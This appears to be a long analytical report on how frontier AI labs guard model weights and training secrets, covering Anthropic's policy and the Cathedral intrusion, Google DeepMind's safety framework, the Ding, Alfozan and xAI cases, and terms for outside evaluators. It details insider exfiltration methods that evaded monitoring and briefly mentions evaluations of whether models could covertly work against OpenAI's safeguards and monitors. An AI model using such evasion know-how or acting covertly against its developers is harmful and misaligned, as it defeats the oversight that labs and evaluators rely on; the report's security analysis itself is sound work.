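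In one of its risk reports, Anthropic lists the security of model weights among its defences against chemical and biological weapons, along with filters that block dangerous answers and rewards for people who find flaws. This helps explain why algorithmic secrets get so little attention. A terrorist group could use stolen weights almost immediately, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough computing power to train a frontier model. Competing companies and states are the most likely to steal a training method.

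In 2023, Anthropic treated algorithmic secrets as a safety matter. It justified the promised compartments as a way to avoid the spread of dangerous models and the "empowerment of bad actors", not to protect its profits. If that reasoning was correct, it should apply more strongly to the more capable models of 2026.

Later changes to the policy could produce better evidence. Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The trust is independent of Anthropic's management and helps choose the company's board. A reviewer could ask who can read the company's training code, but only if the review covered more than model weights.

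### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October 2026, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity start-up founded a few months earlier, had broken into Anthropic's internal systems. The Post based its account on Cathedral's own report. Cathedral was taking part in a program that pays outsiders to find security flaws, and had told Anthropic about its findings in early October.

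Cathedral's researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, according to Inc. Russia. They then turned to sales and administrative software that Anthropic buys from other companies. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

Anthropic gave a narrower account. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact information and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach its source code or model weights. TechRadar adds that employees' conversations with Claude seem to have been safe. The other two outlets describe these as customers' conversations,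 and they are probably right, because TechRadar also mistakes Cathedral's $1.4 billion valuation for Anthropic's.

Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI-based security to businesses and the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had reason to play down the intrusion. The closest to an independent assessment came from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings at the newspaper's request. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have done much better.

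The two accounts do not conflict about Slack. Anthropic's reported denials cover customers' conversations, code and weights, but not messages between employees. Even if the denials are true, a Slack message could still contain an algorithmic secret. Whether Cathedral reached one depends on what the messages contained. An explanation of a compute multiplier could be very valuable to a competitor, but a discussion of release dates would be of little use.

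Infobae describes each AI lab as two companies, a heavily guarded one that builds models and an ordinary one that pays salaries and uses Slack. It argues that recent intruders got into only the ordinary one. This is too generous to the labs, because Infobae itself reports that the Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's internal code repository. Slack also belongs to both companies if researchers use it to discuss their work.

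Compartments should limit how much a single break-in exposes. The public can't tell whether Anthropic's did so in this intrusion, because nobody has published the messages or said which channels Cathedral could open. If a flaw in a sales tool exposed messages about unreleased training methods, the compartments did not extend to Anthropic's connected software, but they may have held if it exposed only general remarks about the models.

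Anthropic had anticipated this kind of attack. In the first version of its policy, it committed to regularly reviewing its suppliers' security, and in its 2025 report it named outside services as a way thieves might remove data. The intrusion does not show that Anthropic failed its ASL-3 standard, because that standard concerns model weights and there is no evidence that Cathedral reached any weights.

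Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity before the start-up reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. A response within a day might interrupt the theft of a large set of weights but would come too late to protect a short message.

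Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing some of its activity. Cathedral disputes this and says it kept its access to data to a minimum. If Anthropic is right, Cathedral's report may understate how far its agents got.

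## What Google DeepMind says, and what is reported about it

Google DeepMind has published a plan for protecting model weights, but it does not cover algorithmic secrets. According to press reports, the company has also tightened its rules on publishing research. Neither the plan nor the reports show whether its researchers can see one another's unpublished work, so compartmentalization is harder to judge there than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

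### How dangerous capabilities lead to security levels

Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. This made it the third frontier AI developer to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review. New versions followed in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. All four centre on "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

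Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these thresholds. If a result passes an alert level, the company examines the model more closely and draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger security, limits on the model's use, or both.

The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had its own scale of security levels, from 0 to 4, but did not match them to particular capabilities. The second version (2025) replaced that scale with RAND's and matched levels to capabilities. The table lists the recommended level for each capability.

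| Capability | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Help with cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Large-scale harmful manipulation | Not covered | 2 | 2+ |
| Substantially faster AI progress | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully automated AI research | 4 | 4 | 4 |

"Level 2+" is Google DeepMind's own addition. RAND's SL2 does not account for insiders. The fourth version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It says these may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and simulated attacks.

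Google DeepMind takes the goals of each level from RAND, but not the specific measures. At SL3, for example, RAND recommends multiparty authorization, while the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) says level 3 "may include" measures to prevent one person from gaining access alone. This lets the company change its methods as technology improves, but gives outsiders no checklist to compare with its practice.

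### A recommendation for automated research

Since February 2025, the framework has recommended level 4, which RAND designed to withstand leading state hacking groups, for models that can fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind reasons that anyone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could quickly develop much more capable ones. The 2026 version defines the threshold as a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

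The text recommends level 4 but does not commit Google to it, and adds that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take it on. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

The company removed that sentence in September 2025, but the new version gave it another way to proceed without level 4. Google can accept the risk from a model if the model's security reaches the recommended level, or if the company "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

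Suppose Google and another company each have a model that can automate AI research, and both protect the weights at level 2. Each could cite the other's security as a match for its own. Google could then judge its security adequate under the framework, even though neither company was near level 4.

Google DeepMind argues that strict security at one company does little for society if a thief can steal an equally capable model from another. This is reasonable if a rival's model is easy to steal, but every company could use the same argument to put off strict security until the others adopt it. Google DeepMind also expects level 4 security to slow research substantially.

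In a post about the February 2025 version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described the recommended security levels as a minimum for the field and said that some of its own practices may exceed them. The post does not give enough detail to tell by how much.

The framework has also become less explicit about pausing. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep a model below the dangerous level, if the model reached an early warning threshold before suitable safeguards were ready. By February 2025, the wording was that a response plan "may involve" a pause. The later versions focus on when the company can consider a model's risk acceptable.

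### What the framework leaves out

In all four versions, the security levels apply to model weights. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's 2024 statement that it limited access to valuable algorithmic secrets, or of Anthropic's 2023 promise to restrict training techniques to people with a need to know.

This gap is notable because of an argument Google DeepMind added in September 2025. The company expects faster AI progress to come from systems that combine several models with the way researchers work, not from one model alone. Stealing a single model's weights would then be less useful, and the company gives this as a reason not to recommend more costly security than level 3.

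By the same reasoning, knowledge of how to build and run those systems becomes more valuable to a thief. A competitor that already had a capable model might gain more from a description of Google's system than from another set of weights.

### Who can reach the weights

The 2024 version is the most specific about access. At level 1, Google would restrict access to the raw files of its most valuable models. At level 2, people outside the core research team could not open the weights on their own, except where the business needed it. At level 3, anyone who could open them alone would have to use a secured workstation with extra activity logging. At level 4, people would generally have no access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval.

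Google DeepMind said only that these measures "may be applied", so the list is not evidence that it used them. Even if it had reached level 2, many employees might still have been able to copy the weights on their own, because the rule exempted the core research team. The company has said that many people have access to a large model's weights, and most of them could have been on that team.

The level 1 measures also included maintaining lists of authorized users and using SLSA, a standard for keeping trustworthy records of how software was built. For a model, these records help a company check that nobody has secretly replaced or altered it, but they don't prevent an authorized employee from reading a training recipe.

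The 2026 version also mentions general controls. Google says it protects its models with its common security infrastructure and its Secure AI Framework, a set of principles that includes detecting attacks and building security into every layer of an AI system. It also says the infrastructure undergoes penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, but the 2026 version does not include the results.

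Google DeepMind's clearest statement about its current staff controls concerns insiders who might misuse a model to cause harm. The company says its existing controls, "such as background checks and access restrictions", deal with this risk well enough at the misuse thresholds it has set. This is good evidence that the company has both controls, but it does not show how many people the restrictions keep out, or whether they cover research notes and training code as well as models.

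According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert level for cyberattacks, but its overall score on AI research tasks was well below the alert level for that area. It reached none of the critical levels, so the framework recommended no particular security level for its weights. Google could still have protected them strictly for commercial reasons.

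Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, is a less clear case. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's safety documents, thezvi writes that Google, in its summary, could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Google DeepMind had said in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that it would add safeguards in such cases too. The framework would recommend level 2+ if the doubt concerned weapons or cyberattacks, but level 3 or 4 if it concerned AI research.

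In a post about the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it was extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities. Such a review could limit how employees use a model, but it would not affect what they know about how the company trained it.

### Tighter rules on publishing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven insider accounts are fairly strong evidence that the rules changed, although some could describe the same few cases.

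Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the account. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said that researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", Google's work introducing the design behind most of today's language models.

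The company reportedly held back some papers for reasons unrelated to protecting its methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says these included papers in which Google's models performed poorly and papers that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A paper about a rival's flaws need not contain Google's algorithmic secrets, so Google may also have wanted to protect its reputation or avoid a dispute.

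The value of a six-month delay depends on how fast the field moves. If better algorithms cut costs fourfold each year, as Dario Amodei has estimated, a rival that got all its improvements from Google's papers would pay about twice as much during the embargo. Real rivals also do their own research, so Google's advantage from delaying any one paper would be much smaller.

The embargo keeps information inside the company but, like any limit on publishing, does not show that the company stops employees from seeing one another's work. The review could even spread the work within the company, because several colleagues have to read a draft before deciding whether to release it.

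The complaints about the two companies reflect this difference. Insiders said that tenting at OpenAI made it harder for teams to work together. The Next Web's article about Google DeepMind quotes the head of Iris.ai, another AI company, who feared that the restrictions would stifle innovation because outsiders would learn less.

The embargo suggests that someone at Google DeepMind decides which research is strategically sensitive. A company has to decide this before it can compartmentalize sensitive work, but it could also decide only when a researcher wants to publish.

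Publishing rules also cannot stop researchers from taking what they know to another company. Fortune (2026) reports that 25% of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI talent.

The embargo may have made this problem worse. Zeki's researchers suggested that it weakened one of the company's main attractions for people who value research, and its staff losses coincided with the tighter rules. That timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the losses, since competitors were also offering AI researchers very large sums. Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the findings.

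### Why the thinner record is hard to interpret

Less is publicly known about internal secrecy at Google DeepMind than at the other two labs. OpenAI insiders and Anthropic's chief executive have described who could learn what inside their companies. The framework and the publishing rules do not cover similar details about Gemini, such as whether an engineer on one team can read another team's training code or learn its plans for the next model.

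Google may have compartments that the framework does not describe. The framework covers only the security needed to address severe risks from AI models, and it says that other considerations may lead Google to apply stricter measures. Protecting commercial secrets would be one such consideration.

Google is also a much larger and older company than OpenAI or Anthropic. It may have restricted access to sensitive projects long before Gemini, in which case employees would be less likely to see the restrictions as news. OpenAI's tenting attracted attention partly because it changed how people worked.

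Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Google DeepMind has compartments, and a 20% chance that someone would have described them publicly if it did. Hearing nothing should then lower the reader's estimate that they exist only to 44%. The estimate would fall further if insiders usually talked about such rules, but compartments are meant to reduce the number of people who can.

Some of the missing detail about Google's controls comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing the company's AI secrets.

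## Court records from Google, OpenAI and xAI

Court papers often describe a company's security in more detail than the company has published. This is partly because prosecutors and companies that bring trade secret cases in the US have to show that the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret.

The test does not require compartments. Maynard Nexsen's *Lessons Learned From Prosecution of Google Employee for Theft of Trade Secrets*, a law firm's advice to employers, mentions limits on access to sensitive material alongside encryption, security audits and nondisclosure agreements. A company that guarded its buildings and network well and had every employee sign a confidentiality agreement might pass the test even if all its staff could read everything.

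### Google's controls in the Ding case

US authorities arrested Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The secrets concerned chips and data centres, not Google DeepMind's training methods. Ding began copying them in 2022, two years before Google DeepMind published its first safety framework.

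The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists Google's security measures, and its *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which added charges, repeats the list almost word for word. Most of the measures either kept outsiders out or recorded what employees did. Google had guards and cameras, made staff scan a badge at the front entrance, and restricted some floors to certain employees. It authenticated every device, required two-factor login and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. A data-loss-prevention system monitored certain transfers to and from the network.

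Google also compared badge records with login records. If someone scanned an employee's badge at one location while the employee's account logged in from another, the system would generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China.

Only one sentence on the list describes a need-to-know rule. Prosecutors wrote that Google restricted certain sensitive information, including the secrets Ding stole, to "a subset of employees whose job duties related to the subject matter". They did not say how large the subset was, but their description is more specific than anything in Google DeepMind's safety framework.

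According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and argued that Google had failed to take reasonable measures to protect them. If the figure is right, the need-to-know rule cannot have meaningfully restricted access to those documents, because so many people can hardly all have needed chip designs for their work. It may still have protected the rest.

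Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury found Ding guilty on every count after deliberating for three hours. To convict him of theft, the jurors must have accepted that Google took reasonable measures to protect at least some of what he took, but they may not have accepted this for all of it. The defence later claimed that the jury had not found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets proven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). The jurors could have doubted those 97 for reasons unrelated to Google's security.

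The verdict does not establish how many people could open the documents, because a jury can decide that Google took reasonable steps to protect a document from outsiders without deciding whether only staff who needed it had access.

### What Ding could reach and how he copied it

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres. His duties included helping graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Google buys from another company, run AI tasks efficiently. Prosecutors said Google authorized him, because of his job, to see confidential information about the data centres' hardware, their software, and the AI models and applications they supported.

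That compartment was broad, and the stolen material included detailed specifications for tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs, and for a custom network card. A narrower rule might have given Ding access to the GPU material but required him to request anything about TPUs. It would also have slowed his work if his software had to work with both kinds of chip.

From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection. They did not explain how, but a monitoring system that recognizes confidential files by their labels or format could presumably miss a new PDF made from pasted text.

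Estimates of how much he took differ, mostly because they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Amount | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential files uploaded | More than 500 | Indictment, March 2024 |
| Confidential files uploaded | More than 1,000 | Superseding indictment, February 2025 |
| Pages of confidential information containing AI trade secrets | More than 2,000 | Justice Department, after the verdict |
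| All pages taken | About 14,000 | Reuters, as relayed by Infobae |
| Documents that prosecutors called trade secrets | 105 | Bloomberg Government |

The page count reported after the verdict comes from the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) calls the 105 items pages, but Bloomberg Government calls them documents, which fits the Justice Department's figure much better.

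Ding uploaded an average of about three files a day, or about 40 pages, based on 1,000 files and 14,000 pages over 346 days. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, the daily average would have been about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. A limit on outgoing data low enough to stop that would also have stopped ordinary work.

### How Google noticed

Google did not detect the original uploads as they happened. On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to another personal account while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December, he told a company investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all non-public information from his job. He did not mention the earlier files, or that he had founded an AI company in China.

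Google seems to have accepted this explanation. Ding kept his network access for three more weeks and resigned by email on 26 December. According to the Justice Department's release after the verdict, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after signing the statement. By then, the files were in his personal account, where Google's internal access rules did not apply.

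Google discovered the theft partly through information from outside its security systems. Around 29 December, it learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his start-up. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had held records of the theft for up to 19 months without recognizing it.

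Google's investigators saw on camera footage that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern. Google's system was designed to produce an alert when an employee's badge was scanned in one place and the employee logged in from another, but prosecutors did not say whether Ding logged in on those days or whether the system produced an alert.

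When Ding was arrested, a Google spokesperson told CBS News that the company had "strict safeguards" and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. The referral does seem to have been quick, since the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, eight days after Google found the old uploads. But the safeguards had not stopped him from building up the collection.

On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Linwei Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage, the more serious charge of stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets remained. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic,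 brazen effort" and sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months.

The ruling matters for security because, on the evidence at trial, Google lost its files to one employee who wanted to start a business, rather than to a well-funded state intelligence service. RAND expects a company at SL3 to withstand that kind of attacker. The US government still treats the case as a national security matter. In October 2026, it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

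### The recording device at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2025, is at a much earlier stage. The Justice Department announced his arrest on 13 October 2026. The allegations come from prosecutors, the FBI and OpenAI, and remain unproven.

The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. It carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, which may be why the public allegations focus on Alfozan's behaviour and include little about the company's access rules.

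OpenAI has a team that searches its offices for surveillance equipment. On about 30 September, the team found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, hidden with toilet paper. Investigators believe that Alfozan installed it two days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). They also believe that the recorder's contents are encrypted.

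Executives often used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. A microphone there could expose secrets even if compartmentalization worked perfectly everywhere else. If five teams each kept a secret from the others but their leaders all briefed the same executives there, a thief who recorded the briefings could learn all five secrets, instead of the one they would learn by recruiting a member of one team.

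Prosecutors allege Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there. If so, OpenAI had a rule about who could use the room, and the dispute is about how it enforced that rule. Cameras allegedly recorded him near the room many times before the team found the device. OpenAI reportedly has fingerprint scanners on some rooms, but no account of the case mentions one on this door.

He allegedly went back on 5 October and looked behind the television, but the device was no longer there. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, calls this a continued breakdown in security, because OpenAI had by its own account restricted his access to parts of the office, suspended his network access and put him on leave. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI took those steps at some point between 30 September and 9 October, the day it fired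 him, and they may have come after his visit. OpenAI was also coordinating the dismissal with the FBI, and the visit gave investigators footage of him apparently checking for the device.

### What an internal search tool can reveal

Alfozan allegedly used a "productivity tool" to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where executives met outside partners. Forlini presumes that the tool was internal. According to a court filing cited in the November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV, he used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters also reports that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

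Alfozan's profile on X said that he worked on OpenAI's "Agents Platform", a job with no obvious need for executives' travel plans. If the allegation is true, there are two likely explanations. Ordinary engineers may have had access to the documents, and the tool only made them easier to find. Or the tool may have had wider access than Alfozan did and passed on material that he could not have opened himself. Limiting the tool to its user's permissions would solve only the second problem.

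An AI tool can also assemble a sensitive answer from harmless pieces. One page might list the members of a team, another the dates of a trip and a third the purpose of a meeting. A company could reasonably let all its employees see each page, but an employee who asks the tool which colleagues will meet a particular minister immediately gets an answer that combines all three. Need-to-know rules usually apply to documents, so they may not protect a secret that no single document contains.

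However, a search tool can also record what people ask. The alleged queries appear in the case against Alfozan, so somebody must have been able to recover them. No public account suggests that OpenAI noticed them before it found the recorder. It would not be surprising if OpenAI had missed them. If 5,000 employees each asked an internal assistant 20 questions a day, software that flagged one in a thousand innocent questions would produce 100 false alarms daily. The same records become much more useful once investigators have a device, a room and a short list of suspects. OpenAI told Forlini that it used its own models to understand the device and to work out who had planted it.

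OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not mention the research ideas and product plans that people discussed in the room. Forlini reports that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak by 13 October, when the investigation was still under way.

### xAI's suits over departing engineers

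Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in the summer of 2025. A month later it sued OpenAI, as Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports. xAI claimed that eight employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her as saying that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". The revised suit focused on Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case permanently, ruling that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed trade secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI induced him to take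 any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

To claim trade secrets, xAI would have had to argue that it took reasonable measures to protect them. Press coverage of the rulings does not describe those measures. The reported grounds for dismissal do not depend on them, so the case could have ended the same way whether xAI had strict compartments or none. The rulings also do not settle whether any of the eight employees took files. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's suit against him is separate.

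The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports that the court found in its June ruling that asking a candidate about previous work does not amount to inducing him to reveal trade secrets. Interviewers will naturally ask such questions, and a researcher who knows how a rival trains its models may give away something useful by answering honestly. The former employer can sue the researcher but will find it hard to hold the new employer responsible. A lab might therefore want compartments, because a researcher who has only known about one project has less to give away.

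### Coverage, enforcement and effect

Set side by side, the cases are informative about different things. The entries for OpenAI and xAI rest on allegations.

| Question | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Access by job duties, according to prosecutors; many documents open to more than 160,000 people, according to the defence | Executive room closed to Alfozan; staff AI tool could find documents on executives' travel | Not described in coverage of the rulings |
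| Enforcement | Uploads logged, but not recognized for up to 19 months | Device found in a search; no sign that anyone noticed the queries earlier | Lawsuits after the employees had left |
| Effect | Ding stole trade secrets that his job let him see | No known leak by mid-October 2026 | No finding on whether secrets left the company |

Ding was among the people allowed access under Google's need-to-know rule, so the rule could have been followed exactly and still not stopped him. Smaller compartments would have reduced what he could take, and reviewing the logs sooner would have given him less time to take it. At OpenAI, Alfozan allegedly went where he was not allowed, so a better lock or an earlier search of the room would have helped more than smaller compartments.

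The dates do not establish that OpenAI catches insiders faster than Google does. OpenAI's team found one recorder about two days after its suspected installation, but a recorder is a physical object that a search can find, while Ding's uploads looked like everyday network traffic. No one outside OpenAI knows whether earlier devices went unnoticed.

Google's record of detection is uneven. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice alleges that the company's security systems detected suspicious activity by another employee, Samaneh Ghandali, and that Google revoked her access in August 2023. Ding's uploads had by then gone unrecognized in the company's logs for more than a year. Prosecutors say that Ghandali also signed a false statement, and that she and the other defendants sometimes photographed documents on a screen, which monitoring of network transfers would not detect.

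## What outside evaluators may see, and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

When a company lets outsiders check its safety work, what it won't show them is useful evidence about secrecy. It has already trusted these people with unreleased models and internal documents, so whatever it still withholds is probably what it most fears losing. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described such limits, while OpenAI was in a public dispute with three safety researchers it had fired over their handling of sensitive information.

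The terms a company sets for outside evaluators can suggest which secrets it values most, but they don't show how it divides information among its own staff, who may be allowed to learn things that evaluators are not.

### Anthropic's exception for model architectures

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

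Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of model architecture, the internal design of a model. Almost any company would keep the first two from visitors. Architecture is the only algorithmic secret on the list. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic said this kind of information had a high risk of leaking.

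The exception limits what employees may tell METR, as well as which files METR can open. Anthropic probably doesn't apply the same limit to its own alignment staff. If they were already barred from hearing about architecture, Anthropic wouldn't have needed to make an exception for METR, although its lawyers might have added one as a precaution.

Anthropic also seems to consider architecture more sensitive than other facts about training. It cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it cannot publish, but says evaluators need to know how its models were trained. METR can therefore learn things about training that the public cannot, but neither has access to information about architecture.

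Telling six more people a secret adds more risk of a leak when few people already know it. Suppose each person who knows an architecture has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it each year. If 200 employees know it, adding six evaluators raises the yearly chance of at least one leak from 63% to 64%. If only ten employees know it, adding them raises the chance from about 5% to about 8%. Excluding METR therefore makes most sense if Anthropic already keeps its architectures within a small group. It could also make sense if Anthropic thinks evaluators are more likely than employees to leak, since METR also works with Anthropic's competitors.

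Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs the company's approval to publish.

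These terms were negotiated, so they only partly reflect what Anthropic wanted to hide. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR had already received unredacted internal documents from Anthropic and interviewed key employees for a review published in October 2025. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider exercise in early 2026, in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write before they answer. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing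 important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much a redaction matters without seeing what was removed.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's terms for a pilot that summer did not let evaluators independently tell readers about redactions. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff or other escorts accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information.

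OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the company's descriptions, which thezvi quotes at length, with limits reported there and in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Main limits |
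|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Relevant checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
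| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and relevant results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the insides of models | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

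OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" and gives source code as an example. But source code does not appear in the specific descriptions for Apollo, METR or Transluce. METR had said in October that such work would ideally involve access to training code comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or "IP protection". The last of these is vaguer than Anthropic's exception for architecture. Intellectual property could cover almost anything about how OpenAI trains its models, so an outsider cannot tell in advance what the company will withhold.

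Apollo describes its publication terms more specifically. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

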